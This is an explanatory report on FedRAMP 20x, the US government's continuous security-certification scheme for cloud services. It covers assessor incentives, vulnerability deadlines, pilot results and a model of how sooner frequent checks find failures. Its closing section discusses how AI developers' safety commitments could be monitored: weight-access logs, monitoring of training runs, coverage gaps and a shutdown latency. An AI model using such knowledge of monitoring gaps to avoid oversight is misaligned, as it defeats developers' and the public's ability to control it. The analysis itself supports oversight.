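The provider chooses and pays the assessor. The assessor therefore has a financial reason to keep the provider happy, particularly since the provider can hire a different firm the following year. FedRAMP once proposed making assessors' prices more visible, but decided after public comment not to request, store or publish them (FedRAMP, 2026). An agency cannot easily tell how much work went into a clean assessment.

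FedRAMP relies on several safeguards. Under the recognition rules published by FedRAMP (2026), an assessor:

- needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), with a check every year and a full reassessment every two years;
- must submit assessments that the provider's demands have not influenced;
- may not assess a service within two years of selling advisory or consulting work on it, unless FedRAMP publishes an exception for a pilot or similar process;
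- permanently loses the chance to regain recognition after FedRAMP has revoked it twice.

CR26 allows the assessor to give advice during an assessment unless doing so is likely to compromise the assessor's objectivity. The assessor may point out unclear evidence or suggest a better test, but may not tell the provider that a particular design will pass, or design the solution and then certify it. In the second pilot, FedRAMP waived the related A2LA requirements to permit advice during assessments.

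There is a good practical case for the arrangement. An assessor who finds the empty-list fault in the first week can tell Larkfield, which can fix it that afternoon. Under a stricter rule, the assessor might have to record the fault without telling Larkfield, which would go on publishing unreliable results until the report arrived. Testing a pipeline also requires long conversations with the engineers who built it, and these are easier if the engineers expect some help in return. FedRAMP still makes the final decision, and agencies can read the assessor's summaries and compare them with the daily data that follow.

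One objection to letting assessors give advice is that they may later have to assess the result. Suppose the assessor suggests in October that Larkfield should count logins as well as account settings, and Larkfield does so. The following October, the same assessor has to judge whether counting logins was a good idea. The two-year gap would probably not prevent this, because it applies to advisory and consulting services, and the rules treat advice given during an assessment separately. FedRAMP's line between general advice and design is sensible, but the assessor and the client decide when a conversation crosses it.

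The safeguards limit open conflicts of interest better than they limit a gradual loss of scepticism. Government-assigned assessors, or payment from a common fund, would address the incentive more directly. CR26 allows FedRAMP itself to assess a service, but only if FedRAMP has prioritised it, and describes this as "extremely rare". Certain AI services were eligible in the second pilot.

### From failed check to deadline

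FedRAMP treats a failed indicator as a vulnerability, so under CR26 it goes through the same process as a software flaw. A breakdown in the checking process also counts as a vulnerability. If Larkfield's query loses its permission to read the account list, Larkfield has to handle that the same way.

Rev5 and 20x providers must both adopt these rules by 7 December 2026. In June, a new CISA directive on prioritising security updates by risk led FedRAMP to bring forward a change that it had promised to make slowly and gently, as Lunato and Hughes (2026) put it.

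Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), the provider must first decide whether an attacker is likely to be able to exploit the vulnerability and whether data from the internet can reach it. The provider must then estimate the harm to federal agencies on a scale from N0 to N5. N0 means exploitation is extremely unlikely to harm any agency, N3 means disruption at one agency, and N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one. A Class C provider should finish this evaluation within five days of detection.

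The ratings determine how soon the provider should act. For Class C, the recommended times, counted from the end of the evaluation, are:

| Potential impact | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

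Within that time, the provider should either remove the weakness or reduce it to a lower impact rating, and the longer deadline for that rating then applies. Larkfield's contractor with text-message codes is an easy case because a replacement security key could arrive the next morning. The login page is on the internet and the account can reach several agencies' documents, so Larkfield might rate the weakness N4 and give itself four days to fix it.

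The time allowed for the 15 accounts on the build server is harder to determine, because it depends on judgements by Larkfield's own staff. They might rate the accounts N4 and likely exploitable, which would allow eight days if the server is not reachable from the internet. If they decided that an attacker was unlikely to exploit the accounts, Larkfield would have 64 days, and a rating of N3 would extend that to 128.

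FedRAMP requires providers to promptly track, evaluate, mitigate, remediate and report every vulnerability they detect, but says only that they "should" do so within the times in the table. Each provider must state in its monthly report whether a vulnerability is overdue or likely to become so, and explain why. If the provider has not fully dealt with a vulnerability within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not intend to, it must label it an "accepted vulnerability" and give its reasons. A provider can therefore leave a vulnerability unfixed for a long time, but it must tell its government customers.

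Those customers may not read the reports closely. FedRAMP generally recommends that agencies review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated above N2. This is reasonable, since a large service may have thousands of minor findings, but it makes the provider's rating more important, because a vulnerability rated N2 gets a longer deadline and the agency usually won't review it.

High ratings also bring extra work, as an engineer choosing between N3 and N4 will know. A Class C provider should treat a likely exploitable vulnerability that is reachable from the internet and rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until it has lowered the rating to N3 or below. For Class A, FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) recommends an initial incident report within six hours at N3 and above, then an update every business day. It requires a final report within three business days of recovery.

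FedRAMP has some safeguards against providers choosing ratings that suit them. Reports must include earlier ratings alongside the current one, so readers can see a downgrade. FedRAMP may demand further details, and reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against the provider's certification. It also argues that careless providers are more likely to suffer a breach, which is true but doesn't help an agency whose data were exposed. The best safeguard is probably the assessor, who can redo a sample of last year's ratings.

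Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* also reports a more general fear that providers will rush to meet the new rules' automation and reporting requirements without becoming much more secure. The rating system gives that fear some basis, because changing a rating is easier than rebuilding a server.

### Telling agencies about changes

Under the older process, a provider that wanted to make a significant change first met with the agency's authorizing official. If they agreed that the change was more than routine, the provider wrote a change request and engaged an assessor, according to FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*. Under CR26, the provider in most cases gives notice of the change instead of asking for permission. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets notice periods that depend on the type of change.

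| Type of change | Example | Notice to agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary patches, new firewall rules | None |
| Adaptive | A replacement scanning tool, another model in an approved AI service | Within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | A new infrastructure supplier, training an AI model on federal customer data | At least 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then within 5 after finishing and 5 after verification |
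| Change of certification class | Moving from Class B to Class C | Needs a new assessment |

An agency may therefore learn about a new AI model up to two weeks after it goes live, unless the model exposes federal data to a new service. In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change before sending the notices.

Change notices could shorten the nine months in which Larkfield's 15 accounts go unnoticed. A notice must include a plan for verifying or validating the affected indicators. To write that plan for the build server, someone at Larkfield would have to ask which indicators the server affected, and login security is an obvious candidate. But Larkfield classifies its own changes, and if its engineers regard connecting one more server as routine, nobody writes a notice or a plan. Larkfield must keep a record of how it classified the change. FedRAMP can ask to see that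 record, but would need some reason to ask.

### Reports, reviews and trust centres

Every three months, the provider sends agencies an "ongoing certification report". Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), the report summarises changes to the certification data, changes planned for the next three months, accepted vulnerabilities and transformative changes. It also lists the agencies that use the service directly. The provider must either describe its reportable incidents or attest that there were none. The attestation is useful because agencies might otherwise be unable to tell whether a report that mentions no incidents means that none occurred or that nobody checked.

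Agencies must review each report and consider whether the changes affect the risk they accepted when they authorized the service. They can send questions, and the provider must share an anonymized summary of the questions and answers with everyone.

The provider also holds a live quarterly review, which is recommended for Class B and appears to be mandatory for Classes C and D. It should happen three to ten business days after the report. FedRAMP discourages providers from inviting outsiders, because agencies speak less freely in front of them, but by default it does not count the independent assessor as an outsider. FedRAMP also asks providers to avoid scheduling reports at the beginning, middle or end of a quarter, so that hundreds don't arrive in the same week.

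FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026) requires providers to store and share this material through a compatible "trust centre", an online repository that the provider runs or rents. The repository must make the data available through an API, a connection that lets an agency's software collect the files without staff downloading them. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of CR26, would also have required agencies' compliance tools to read and produce both JSON and OSCAL.

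Providers now control access to their own packages, and FedRAMP no longer acts as an intermediary. A provider that refuses an agency's request must notify FedRAMP within five business days, which makes it harder to turn away an inconvenient customer quietly. Providers have to give the public only basic facts, such as a description of the service, contact details, the name of the current assessor and the date of the next report. They don't have to publish indicator results, so a member of the public could learn who assessed Larkfield but might never see its daily login figures.

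### Corrective action plans and public status

When a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP can require a corrective action plan with deadlines. The plan can require the provider to report vulnerabilities more often, and to delay significant changes or get advance approval for them, which CR26 otherwise no longer requires. FedRAMP (2026) gives a provider without proper incident procedures three months to put them in place, with revocation possible.

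Since 17 July 2026, the public marketplace has had a "FedRAMP Certified (In Remediation)" status and has clearly marked product pages when a plan is in force, according to FedRAMP's changelog. FedRAMP says each page also has a dated history of status changes, plan updates and repair progress. A buyer may want this history because the current status doesn't show problems the provider has already fixed, even if there were three in two years.

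Revocation severely penalizes the provider and also hurts the agencies that depend on the service. The intermediate status lets FedRAMP embarrass a provider without making its customers switch products immediately.

### Security Inbox tests

FedRAMP runs one recurring test itself. Every quarter, it sends an "Emergency Test" message to the security address of each certified service and checks whether the provider responds. It began these tests after its 2025 emergency messages failed to get through. The default deadline for a Class D provider is 12 hours. Class C providers have until 3 p.m. Eastern Time on the second business day, Class B until the third and Class A until the fifth.

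The test in July 2026 was the third, and the first with immediate consequences. FedRAMP sent the message on 7 July and gave providers until 5 p.m. on 14 July to complete the required actions. It sent four rounds of follow-up messages, searched its own records for other contacts and asked for help from the agencies using services that had not replied.

According to FedRAMP, 652 services (about 99 per cent) responded and 10 did not. FedRAMP named all ten, including products from Accenture Federal Services, Forcepoint and CGI Federal, and put them in remediation pending revocation. Their providers had until 4 August to submit a corrective action plan, with the repair due by the end of that month, or they would lose certification the next day. Providers that answered late also had to submit plans. FedRAMP told every agency about them but did not publish their names if the plans arrived on time.

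An inbox is a small part of a security programme, and a provider could answer within minutes while leaving its build server open to anyone with a password. But the evidence is unusually good for what it covers. FedRAMP tests the outcome directly and gives every certified service the same task, without relying on the provider's own pipeline or on an assessor the provider pays. The resulting numbers are easy to compare, unlike most indicator results.

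The main weakness is that FedRAMP must announce each test at least ten business days in advance, so a provider that ignores its inbox all year could assign someone to watch it for two weeks. Ten services still failed in July despite the warning and reminders, and FedRAMP reports that the most common mistake is an inbox that cannot receive FedRAMP's email. It plans to add response times to the marketplace over the next year, which would show buyers more than a pass or a fail. FedRAMP announced the next test on 10 November.

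## What the pilots showed, and how much sooner frequent checks find failures

FedRAMP tested 20x with volunteers in two pilots before opening it to every provider. The pilots showed that companies could produce the new kind of evidence and that reviewers could work with it. Neither pilot measured whether frequent checks find more security failures than a yearly assessment, or how much sooner they find them. A rough calculation heavily favours frequent checks, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in practice.

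### The two pilots

Any provider could enter the first pilot. FedRAMP (2025) asked participants only to make an initial attempt at automating the validation of every indicator, have an independent assessor examine the approach, and show FedRAMP how they had done it. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions between 30 May and 18 August 2025. It pointed out that this was more services than its former Joint Authorization Board had processed in its last four years, but receiving a submission is much less work than processing one.

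By the end of the pilot in September, FedRAMP had completed only 13 reviews. It blamed unexpectedly high demand, and a government shutdown from 1 October to 13 November then delayed the rest. FedRAMP's official timeline counts an initial 12 authorizations, so nearly every provider that completed a review seems to have passed. They may well have deserved to, but a pilot in which almost nobody fails is a weak test of whether reviewers would recognise an insecure service. FedRAMP did not report planting any faults to test this.

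The volunteers were also unusual. According to FedRAMP (2025), the first four to receive authorizations, in July 2025, were Flock Safety, InfusionPoints, Meridian Knowledge Solutions and Vanta. Vanta sells compliance software, and tools of that kind were the largest category of submissions. A company that sells automated compliance evidence ought to be good at producing it, and has a commercial reason to show that it can. An ordinary provider with fifteen-year-old software might have found the task much harder. Even among these volunteers, FedRAMP found that submissions ranged from extremely high quality to "terribly confusing".

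The second pilot, at the Moderate level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. It was more selective than the first, admitting only providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services on FedRAMP's priority list, and services FedRAMP considered critical, such as trust centres and compliance tools. FedRAMP limited the first of two cohorts to three participants to move quickly. It received 14 qualifying submissions, authorized the first cohort on 6 March, and had authorized six more services by 27 April.

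FedRAMP also noted that these reviews went faster when reviewers could open the submission without delay, when the files followed a consistent schema, when the provider briefly explained the purpose of each piece of evidence, and when the assessor's comments appeared beside the provider's results. Some providers clearly defined what would count as a failed validation, and some assessors read the validation code. Both practices probably improved the quality of the reviews as well as their speed. FedRAMP did not publish review times with and without any of these practices, so these are observations from experienced reviewers rather than measured effects.

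Assessors liked the collaborative style of the second pilot but were unsure how deeply to test and how much of each service to cover, which makes the results harder to interpret. If one assessor reads every query and another reads only three, both may report that a provider's checks work, and an agency cannot tell from their reports how likely either was to find a fault.

After the first pilot, FedRAMP concluded that the indicators could replace static yearly assessments while improving confidence and overall security, but it published no measurements of either improvement. After the second, it added that trends in validation data make users more confident. This is plausible, but trends in wrong data would have the same effect. For example, a run of daily passes from Larkfield, the invented provider, would reassure an agency even if the query left out the build server.

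20x is probably not the main reason FedRAMP's reviews have become much faster, because most of the backlog went through the older path. GSA's *FSCAC June 8 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026) records the figures that the programme's director, Pete Waterman, gave to the Federal Secure Cloud Advisory Committee, which advises GSA. When Waterman took over in 2024, more than 100 systems were waiting for review, with projected waits of 12 to 16 months. Reviews now take 22 to 25 days on average. FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, but only about a dozen came from the 20x pilot. Waterman reported that FedRAMP had moved more of its staff to technical reviews, which probably explains part of the improvement.

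### A participant's account

*Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025) is the most detailed account from a participant. The RMF is NIST's Risk Management Framework, the general procedure federal agencies use to manage security risk. Teuscher led several submissions to the first pilot and had earlier worked as a security engineer for a company that sells FedRAMP compliance software. The report is a field study of that experience and has no comparison group.

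Teuscher's team needed one or two full-time engineers and relied on AI tools and work already done for earlier audits. A Rev5 security plan often exceeds 800 to 1,000 pages, so a submission from such a small team suggests that 20x reduces paperwork. But Teuscher does not report the hours or cost of an equivalent Rev5 application, and a company without the earlier audits would have had more to do.

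Teuscher says that some early design decisions save compliance work for years afterwards. For example, the team's vulnerability scanner normally runs on a server with its own operating system, which somebody has to patch and monitor. The engineers instead ran it in containers, small packages of software that share a managed system underneath, so they had no operating system of their own to secure or report on.

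FedRAMP found that no participants in the first pilot were interested in actively reusing assessments such as SOC 2, but Teuscher reports reusing much of the evidence and tooling from such audits with great success. Both can be true, because a company may reuse a database query it wrote for an accountant without wanting to submit the accountant's report.

Teuscher writes that 20x reduces the time and cost of certification and gives a more accurate picture of a system than its documents do. The first claim fits the team's experience, but for the second, Teuscher gives no count of the failures that automated checks found or missed. The report cites FedRAMP web pages retrieved in June 2025, before the first authorizations, so it mainly covers preparing evidence and has little on dealing with the results afterward.

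### The programme in late 2026

In August 2025, FedRAMP hoped to make both lower levels of 20x widely available by January 2026. It did not open applications for Classes B and C until 31 August 2026, partly because of the shutdown.

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, was the first provider to earn a Class C certification under the full rules. The certification covers the security of its cloud service. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) lists seven Class A certifications, 12 pilot certifications at Class B and about 14 at Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. No provider yet had a full Class B certification or any 20x certification at Class D. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

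The 20x services are therefore still a small minority. GSA's *FSCAC July 27 2026 public meeting agenda and minutes* (2026) list 590 certified services in total and 3,320 active agency authorizations. FedRAMP believes that agencies already use the pilot services widely, but Will reports that it lacks the data to show this. In October, FedRAMP began marking pilot certifications separately in its marketplace, which helps buyers because the pilot rules were looser and the evidence requirements have since changed.

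### How long a failure goes unnoticed

FedRAMP's chief of staff, Ryan Hoesing, would rather see the daily percentage of logins that used multi-factor authentication than a screenshot of the setting, according to Fed Gov Today's interview *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*. Carahsoft, which resells technology to government, presented the interview.

A simple model shows how much the frequency could matter. Suppose a safeguard fails at a random moment and stays broken until a check finds it. Checks come every T days, and each has a probability s of catching a failure that exists, regardless of what earlier checks found. On average, the failure begins halfway between two checks, so the first check comes after T/2 days. Each miss adds another T days, and the average number of misses before a success is 1/s − 1. Adding the two parts gives:

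mean delay = T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

Nobody has measured s for FedRAMP's assessors or for automated checks, so any value is a guess. If a skilled assessor checks once a year and finds 90 per cent of existing failures each time, the mean delay before a failure is found is 223 days. For a crude automated check that runs every three days and finds only 50 per cent, it is 4.5 days. The table adds other intervals and the chance of catching a failure that somebody happens to repair after ten days.

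| Interval between checks | Assumed s | Mean delay | Chance of catching a 10-day lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.9 | 669 days | 0.8% |
| 1 year | 0.9 | 223 days | 2.5% |
| 30 days | 0.5 | 45 days | 17% |
| 7 days | 0.5 | 10.5 days | 61% |
| 3 days | 0.5 | 4.5 days | 90% |
| 1 day | 0.5 | 1.5 days | 99.9% |

The last column is probably the stronger argument for 20x. A yearly assessment has only a 10 in 365 chance of falling within a ten-day lapse, so it will almost always miss one, however skilled the assessor. The lapse may still matter long after it is repaired, because an intruder who got in during it can remain.

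The comparison between 223 days and 4.5 days exaggerates the advantage of 20x in some ways. Rev5 providers already scan for known vulnerabilities every month, and CR26 requires those in Classes C and D to check their machine-based resources monthly. Measured against the monthly row, 20x at Class C finds a failure about ten times sooner, not fifty. A competent provider on either path will also have its own alarms, which catch many failures within minutes. The 223 days is the average time until a yearly assessment would reveal the failure, but the provider may have known about it from the first day.

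Larkfield also has to repair a failure after finding it. If it rated a weakness's potential impact N4 and thought an attacker unlikely to exploit it, Larkfield could take five days to evaluate the weakness and another 64 to fix it. With a detection delay of 4.5 days, the weakness would last about 74 days. Checking daily instead of every three days would save three of those days, so Larkfield's customers would gain more from a faster repair.

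### When the same check repeats the same mistake

The model's most doubtful assumption is that each check has an independent chance of finding a failure. A script that misses a failure one night will normally miss it every night until someone changes the script, whereas a person who misses it may notice it on a later check.

A check with an s of 0.5 can catch half of all failures in two ways. If it has a 50% chance of catching any given failure each time it runs, the mean delay at three-day intervals is 4.5 days. If it always catches one half of the possible failures and never catches the other, the first half go undiscovered for 1.5 days on average and the second half for 223, until the yearly assessor finds them. The overall mean is then about 112 days, about 25 times as long as in the first case. Automated checks are probably closer to the second kind.

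Failures outside a check's coverage have the same effect. In the earlier firewall example, an automatic check tested 36 of a network's 40 points of entry. If a fault is equally likely at any point, the check runs every three days with an s of 0.5, and the yearly assessor examines all 40 points, the mean delay is about 26 days. The four points that the automatic check doesn't test account for 22 of those days. Running the check daily would reduce the mean to 24 days. Extending it to two of those four points would reduce the mean to 15 days, even with the check still running every three days.

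These calculations assume that the assessor eventually checks what the script omits. If the assessor works from the same incomplete list as the script, the failure will go undetected however often the checks run.

A second method helps if it fails for different reasons. Larkfield's settings check and login check both use data from the identity provider, so both miss the 15 local accounts on the build server. Larkfield would do better to replace one of them with a direct query of each server's account list. That query might be slower and less reliable, but it would cover local accounts.

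The model also assumes that failures begin at random moments. In practice, many begin with a change, such as a help desk resetting an account or an engineer connecting a server. A check that runs automatically after each change could find such a failure within minutes. CR26 encourages this by requiring notices of significant changes to include a verification plan. But according to GSA's minutes, fewer than a quarter of certified providers had adopted the new notification process in June 2026, although industry had long asked for it.

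### False alarms

More checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose a provider runs one check a day for each of the 46 indicators, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of reporting a failure when nothing is wrong. The provider will get about 168 false alarms a year, or nearly one every two days. Running two checks for each indicator would double that number.

If the service also has 12 real failures a year and the checks catch them all, only 7 per cent of the alarms will be real. At an hour each, the 168 false alarms would take one person about four weeks a year. Most cloud companies can spare that time. The harder problem is that engineers who have investigated a dozen harmless alarms in a row tend to investigate the next one less carefully.

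Some apparent false alarms are useful, because FedRAMP treats a breakdown in the checking process as a vulnerability. If a check fails because the identity provider did not respond, the accounts may be fine, but the cloud provider has learned that its pipeline can stop working.

The provider can reduce the remaining false alarms by raising an alarm only after two failed checks in a row. If the errors are independent, this cuts the number from 168 to fewer than two a year. It also delays every real alarm by a day and misses lapses that last only one day, such as the Larkfield contractor's use of text-message codes. An agency that received the daily data could still find that lapse, so the provider should record every failed check, including those that don't raise an alarm. The rule doesn't help when a script has a persistent fault, because the script will raise the same false alarm every morning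 until an engineer repairs it or switches it off.

Someone at the agency also has to use the data. A member of FedRAMP's advisory committee from Salesforce warned in July that agencies may lack the tools to take in larger amounts of machine-readable evidence, according to GSA's minutes, and the committee made this one of its two priorities. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined three security practices at four agencies and found them only partly in place for five of eight systems. Among other things, it recommended that the State Department review the monitoring material its cloud provider supplied. Sending that material every three days would not have helped, because the department was not fully reviewing what it already received.

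### Evidence on breaches

FedRAMP's recaps of the pilots, the advisory committee's minutes and Teuscher's report contain no breach rates, so the claim that 20x services suffer fewer breaches than Rev5 services is unproven.

Whether 20x reduces breaches will probably remain unknown for years, because breaches are rare and there are few 20x services. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of Rev5 services suffer a serious breach each year. Even if 20x made no difference, the 34 or so services with a 20x certification in November 2026 would have about a 50 per cent chance of going a year without one. If 20x halved the rate to 1 per cent, FedRAMP would need roughly 2,300 service-years on each path to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 34 services, that would take about 68 years. FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services, which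 would make the comparison feasible.

A fair comparison would also need to account for how many agencies use each service. According to GSA's July figures, services certified within the past five years averaged 3.4 active agency authorizations, compared with 9.5 for older ones. A service with more government customers is a more attractive target, so newer 20x services could have fewer breaches for reasons unrelated to their evidence.

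FedRAMP could get evidence sooner by measuring detection directly. It could ask a sample of providers on both paths to let an assessor plant harmless faults, such as a dummy account with a weak login method, and record how many days pass before anyone reports each one. A few hundred planted faults would give a usable estimate of s and show which kinds of fault the checks never catch. FedRAMP's rules already let an assessor test a provider's tools, so the main obstacles are cost and the provider's consent.

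FedRAMP's security inbox tests come closest to a before-and-after comparison. After the failed emergency messages of 2025, about 99 per cent of services responded in July 2026. FedRAMP gave no percentage for 2025, it announced the 2026 test in advance, and providers on both paths took part. The improvement is still good evidence that repeated testing with consequences changes what providers do, at least for a task as simple as answering a message.

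### What 20x would have changed at Microsoft

The failures of the older process are better documented. In 2026, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software that US government agencies and defence contractors use for sensitive data. The investigation drew on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

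The Justice Department authorized GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. By October 2023 they had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions but still did not have the diagrams, so FedRAMP ended the process. A new team tried again in 2024 and completed reviews of only two of the product's many services. It found problems with vulnerability scanning and timely repairs, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because several agencies already depended on it.

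Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation throughout, and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams the program wanted. The company also said it had since met the conditions. ProPublica did not report a breach of GCC High, though in 2023 Chinese state hackers stole senior officials' email from GCC, a cheaper version that FedRAMP had also authorized.

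20x would probably have helped most by changing the order of events. On the old path, an agency often authorized a product before FedRAMP did, so the product could spread through government while reviewers were still asking questions. On the 20x path, a provider gets certified before agencies use the package to make their own decisions. Under that order, FedRAMP could have refused GCC High in 2020 without disrupting anyone. However, agencies can still adopt an uncertified product by authorizing it internally, and once several have done so, FedRAMP is again under pressure not to refuse it.

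The effect of machine-readable evidence is less certain. Under 20x, Microsoft would have had to measure its encryption, for example by reporting the share of connections between servers that were encrypted. But people involved in building its cloud services told ProPublica that the company's own engineers had struggled to map the architecture, and a company that can't diagram its data flows may not be able to list them for a script either. Microsoft could have reported that 100 per cent of known connections were encrypted. That might have been true, but it would have answered the reviewers' question less well than the missing diagram would have. An assessor who insisted on knowing whether the figure covered every connection could have exposed the gap within weeks, but would have needed the same information that Microsoft had failed to supply for years.

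The assessor's incentives would have been much the same under 20x, because the provider still chooses and pays the assessor. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, had privately admitted they could not get enough information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully examine. Coalfire declined to respond. Assessors under 20x must write a finding for each indicator, which makes a vague overall endorsement harder.

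FedRAMP also has fewer people to resist a large supplier, with about 30 staff and a budget of roughly $10 million a year. Some former staff told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says FedRAMP's job is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. GCC High should have failed even by that narrower standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was missing information.

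The indicators would probably have missed one problem that was discovered later. In 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain government systems, including GCC High, although the Justice Department barred people who were not US citizens from such work. Microsoft says it told Justice officials about the practice before 2020, but acknowledges that the written security plan did not mention it. A daily login check like Larkfield's would have recorded whether those engineers used security keys, but not where they were, unless it had been designed to record location too.

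## Which AI safety practices could be checked by standing indicators

Several AI companies already produce FedRAMP 20x evidence, but it covers only the security of the cloud services they sell to the US government. A safety indicator, the hypothetical AI counterpart of a key security indicator, would have to start from the promises in the developer's own safety framework. A program could check some of those promises every night, but others depend on a few executives' judgment of incomplete evidence.

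### What the AI companies' certificates cover

OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had passed 20x at the Moderate level, now Class C. FedRAMP lists this as a pilot certification with one agency authorization. According to Will, Perplexity's full Class C certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use its enterprise product and API. Google's Gemini for Government has a pilot certification at Class B. Anthropic has begun the 20x process, but FedRAMP lists its product as not yet certified. Agencies can already use Anthropic's models through Claude for Government and through Amazon and Google cloud services, all of which Anthropic says have FedRAMP High authorization.

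FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) determines how much of a company such a certificate covers. The provider must identify every "information resource" that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect their confidentiality, integrity or availability. These resources, which include employees and policies as well as machines, make up the certified service. Federal customer data are whatever an agency or its users supply, but not account details or usage statistics.

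OpenAI runs a separate government version of its service to meet FedRAMP's rules. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, government customers get an error if their software contacts the commercial address. The government version offers every flagship GPT model in the commercial API, so agencies and the public use largely the same models, but the certificate applies only to the government service around them. Anthropic also distinguishes models from the services that provide them, describing AI models in its FAQ as "software components, not cloud services".

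The servers that run a model for an agency are therefore in scope, as is an engineer who can read the agency's conversations. A test of whether the model can help someone design a pathogen is out of scope, because the result does not affect the security of the agency's files. Training is mostly out of scope too, since OpenAI does not train its models on these customers' data. If someone stole a model's weights from a research cluster, that would be among the worst safety failures a developer could have, but it might not affect any federal documents.

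Internal use of an unreleased model is usually out of scope for the same reason. One likely exception is an unreleased model that writes and deploys code for the developer's government service. An engineer with the same permissions would be in scope, and on a literal reading of the rule, the model would be too. Even then, the assessor would only need to ask whether the model could damage or leak federal data.

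FedRAMP allows a provider to attach a supplement about resources outside the certified service if the provider keeps it separate and labels it clearly. An AI developer could use this supplement to send safety indicators to its government customers through the existing trust centre. But FedRAMP does not certify anything in the supplement, and its examples of suitable content include marketing material.

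### States, events and judgments

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. In August, OpenAI added details about its research computers in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

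The commitments in these documents fall roughly into three kinds. Some describe a state that should hold all the time, some describe an event that should happen by a certain point, and some require a person to make a judgment.

| Commitment | Developer | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt unreleased weights, require several people to approve access, and log it | OpenAI | State |
| Isolate higher-risk research workloads from the internet | OpenAI | State |
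| Keep classifiers running that guard against help with biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | State |
| Run a set of evaluations before deploying a model | OpenAI | Event |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities by the required deadline | OpenAI | Event |
| Publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months | Anthropic | Event |
| Decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability | OpenAI and Anthropic | Judgment |
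| Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable | OpenAI and Anthropic | Judgment |

System states are the closest to what 20x already checks. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring a hardware security device, a written justification and a colleague's approval for access to model weights. Each step can leave a log entry that a program can check. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait. An attempt to open them would be an unusually good indicator because no employee has a reason to do so, and false alarms should therefore be rare.

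It is harder to check whether a control covers everything it should. Until this summer, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. A daily report could have shown every monitored run in good order while omitting the rest. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a certain capability. To check whether OpenAI follows that rule, a program would have to compare the monitoring system's list of runs with a separate list from the software that assigns jobs to computers.

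A program can easily check whether an event happened on time, but a developer that cares only about that indicator may run worse tests to meet the deadline. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had once completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. A program would have flagged the delay on the first day. But Anthropic also said that its teams had used the extra time to improve the tests, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

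Some deadlines also start only after a judgment. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed. A company that takes two months to decide can still publish on time. OpenAI similarly aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity, so the deadline doesn't apply to activity the system misses.

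OpenAI can halt the output of models running in research within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on safeguards that OpenAI described in November. The company could test this limit with an unannounced drill every week and publish the time taken, much as FedRAMP tests security inboxes.

OpenAI's decisions about its recent model Astra show how a judgment differs from a deadline. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of evaluations and expert advice, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking ability. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra had reached that level. No single score settled the matter. OpenAI's governance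 framework calls such a decision a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.

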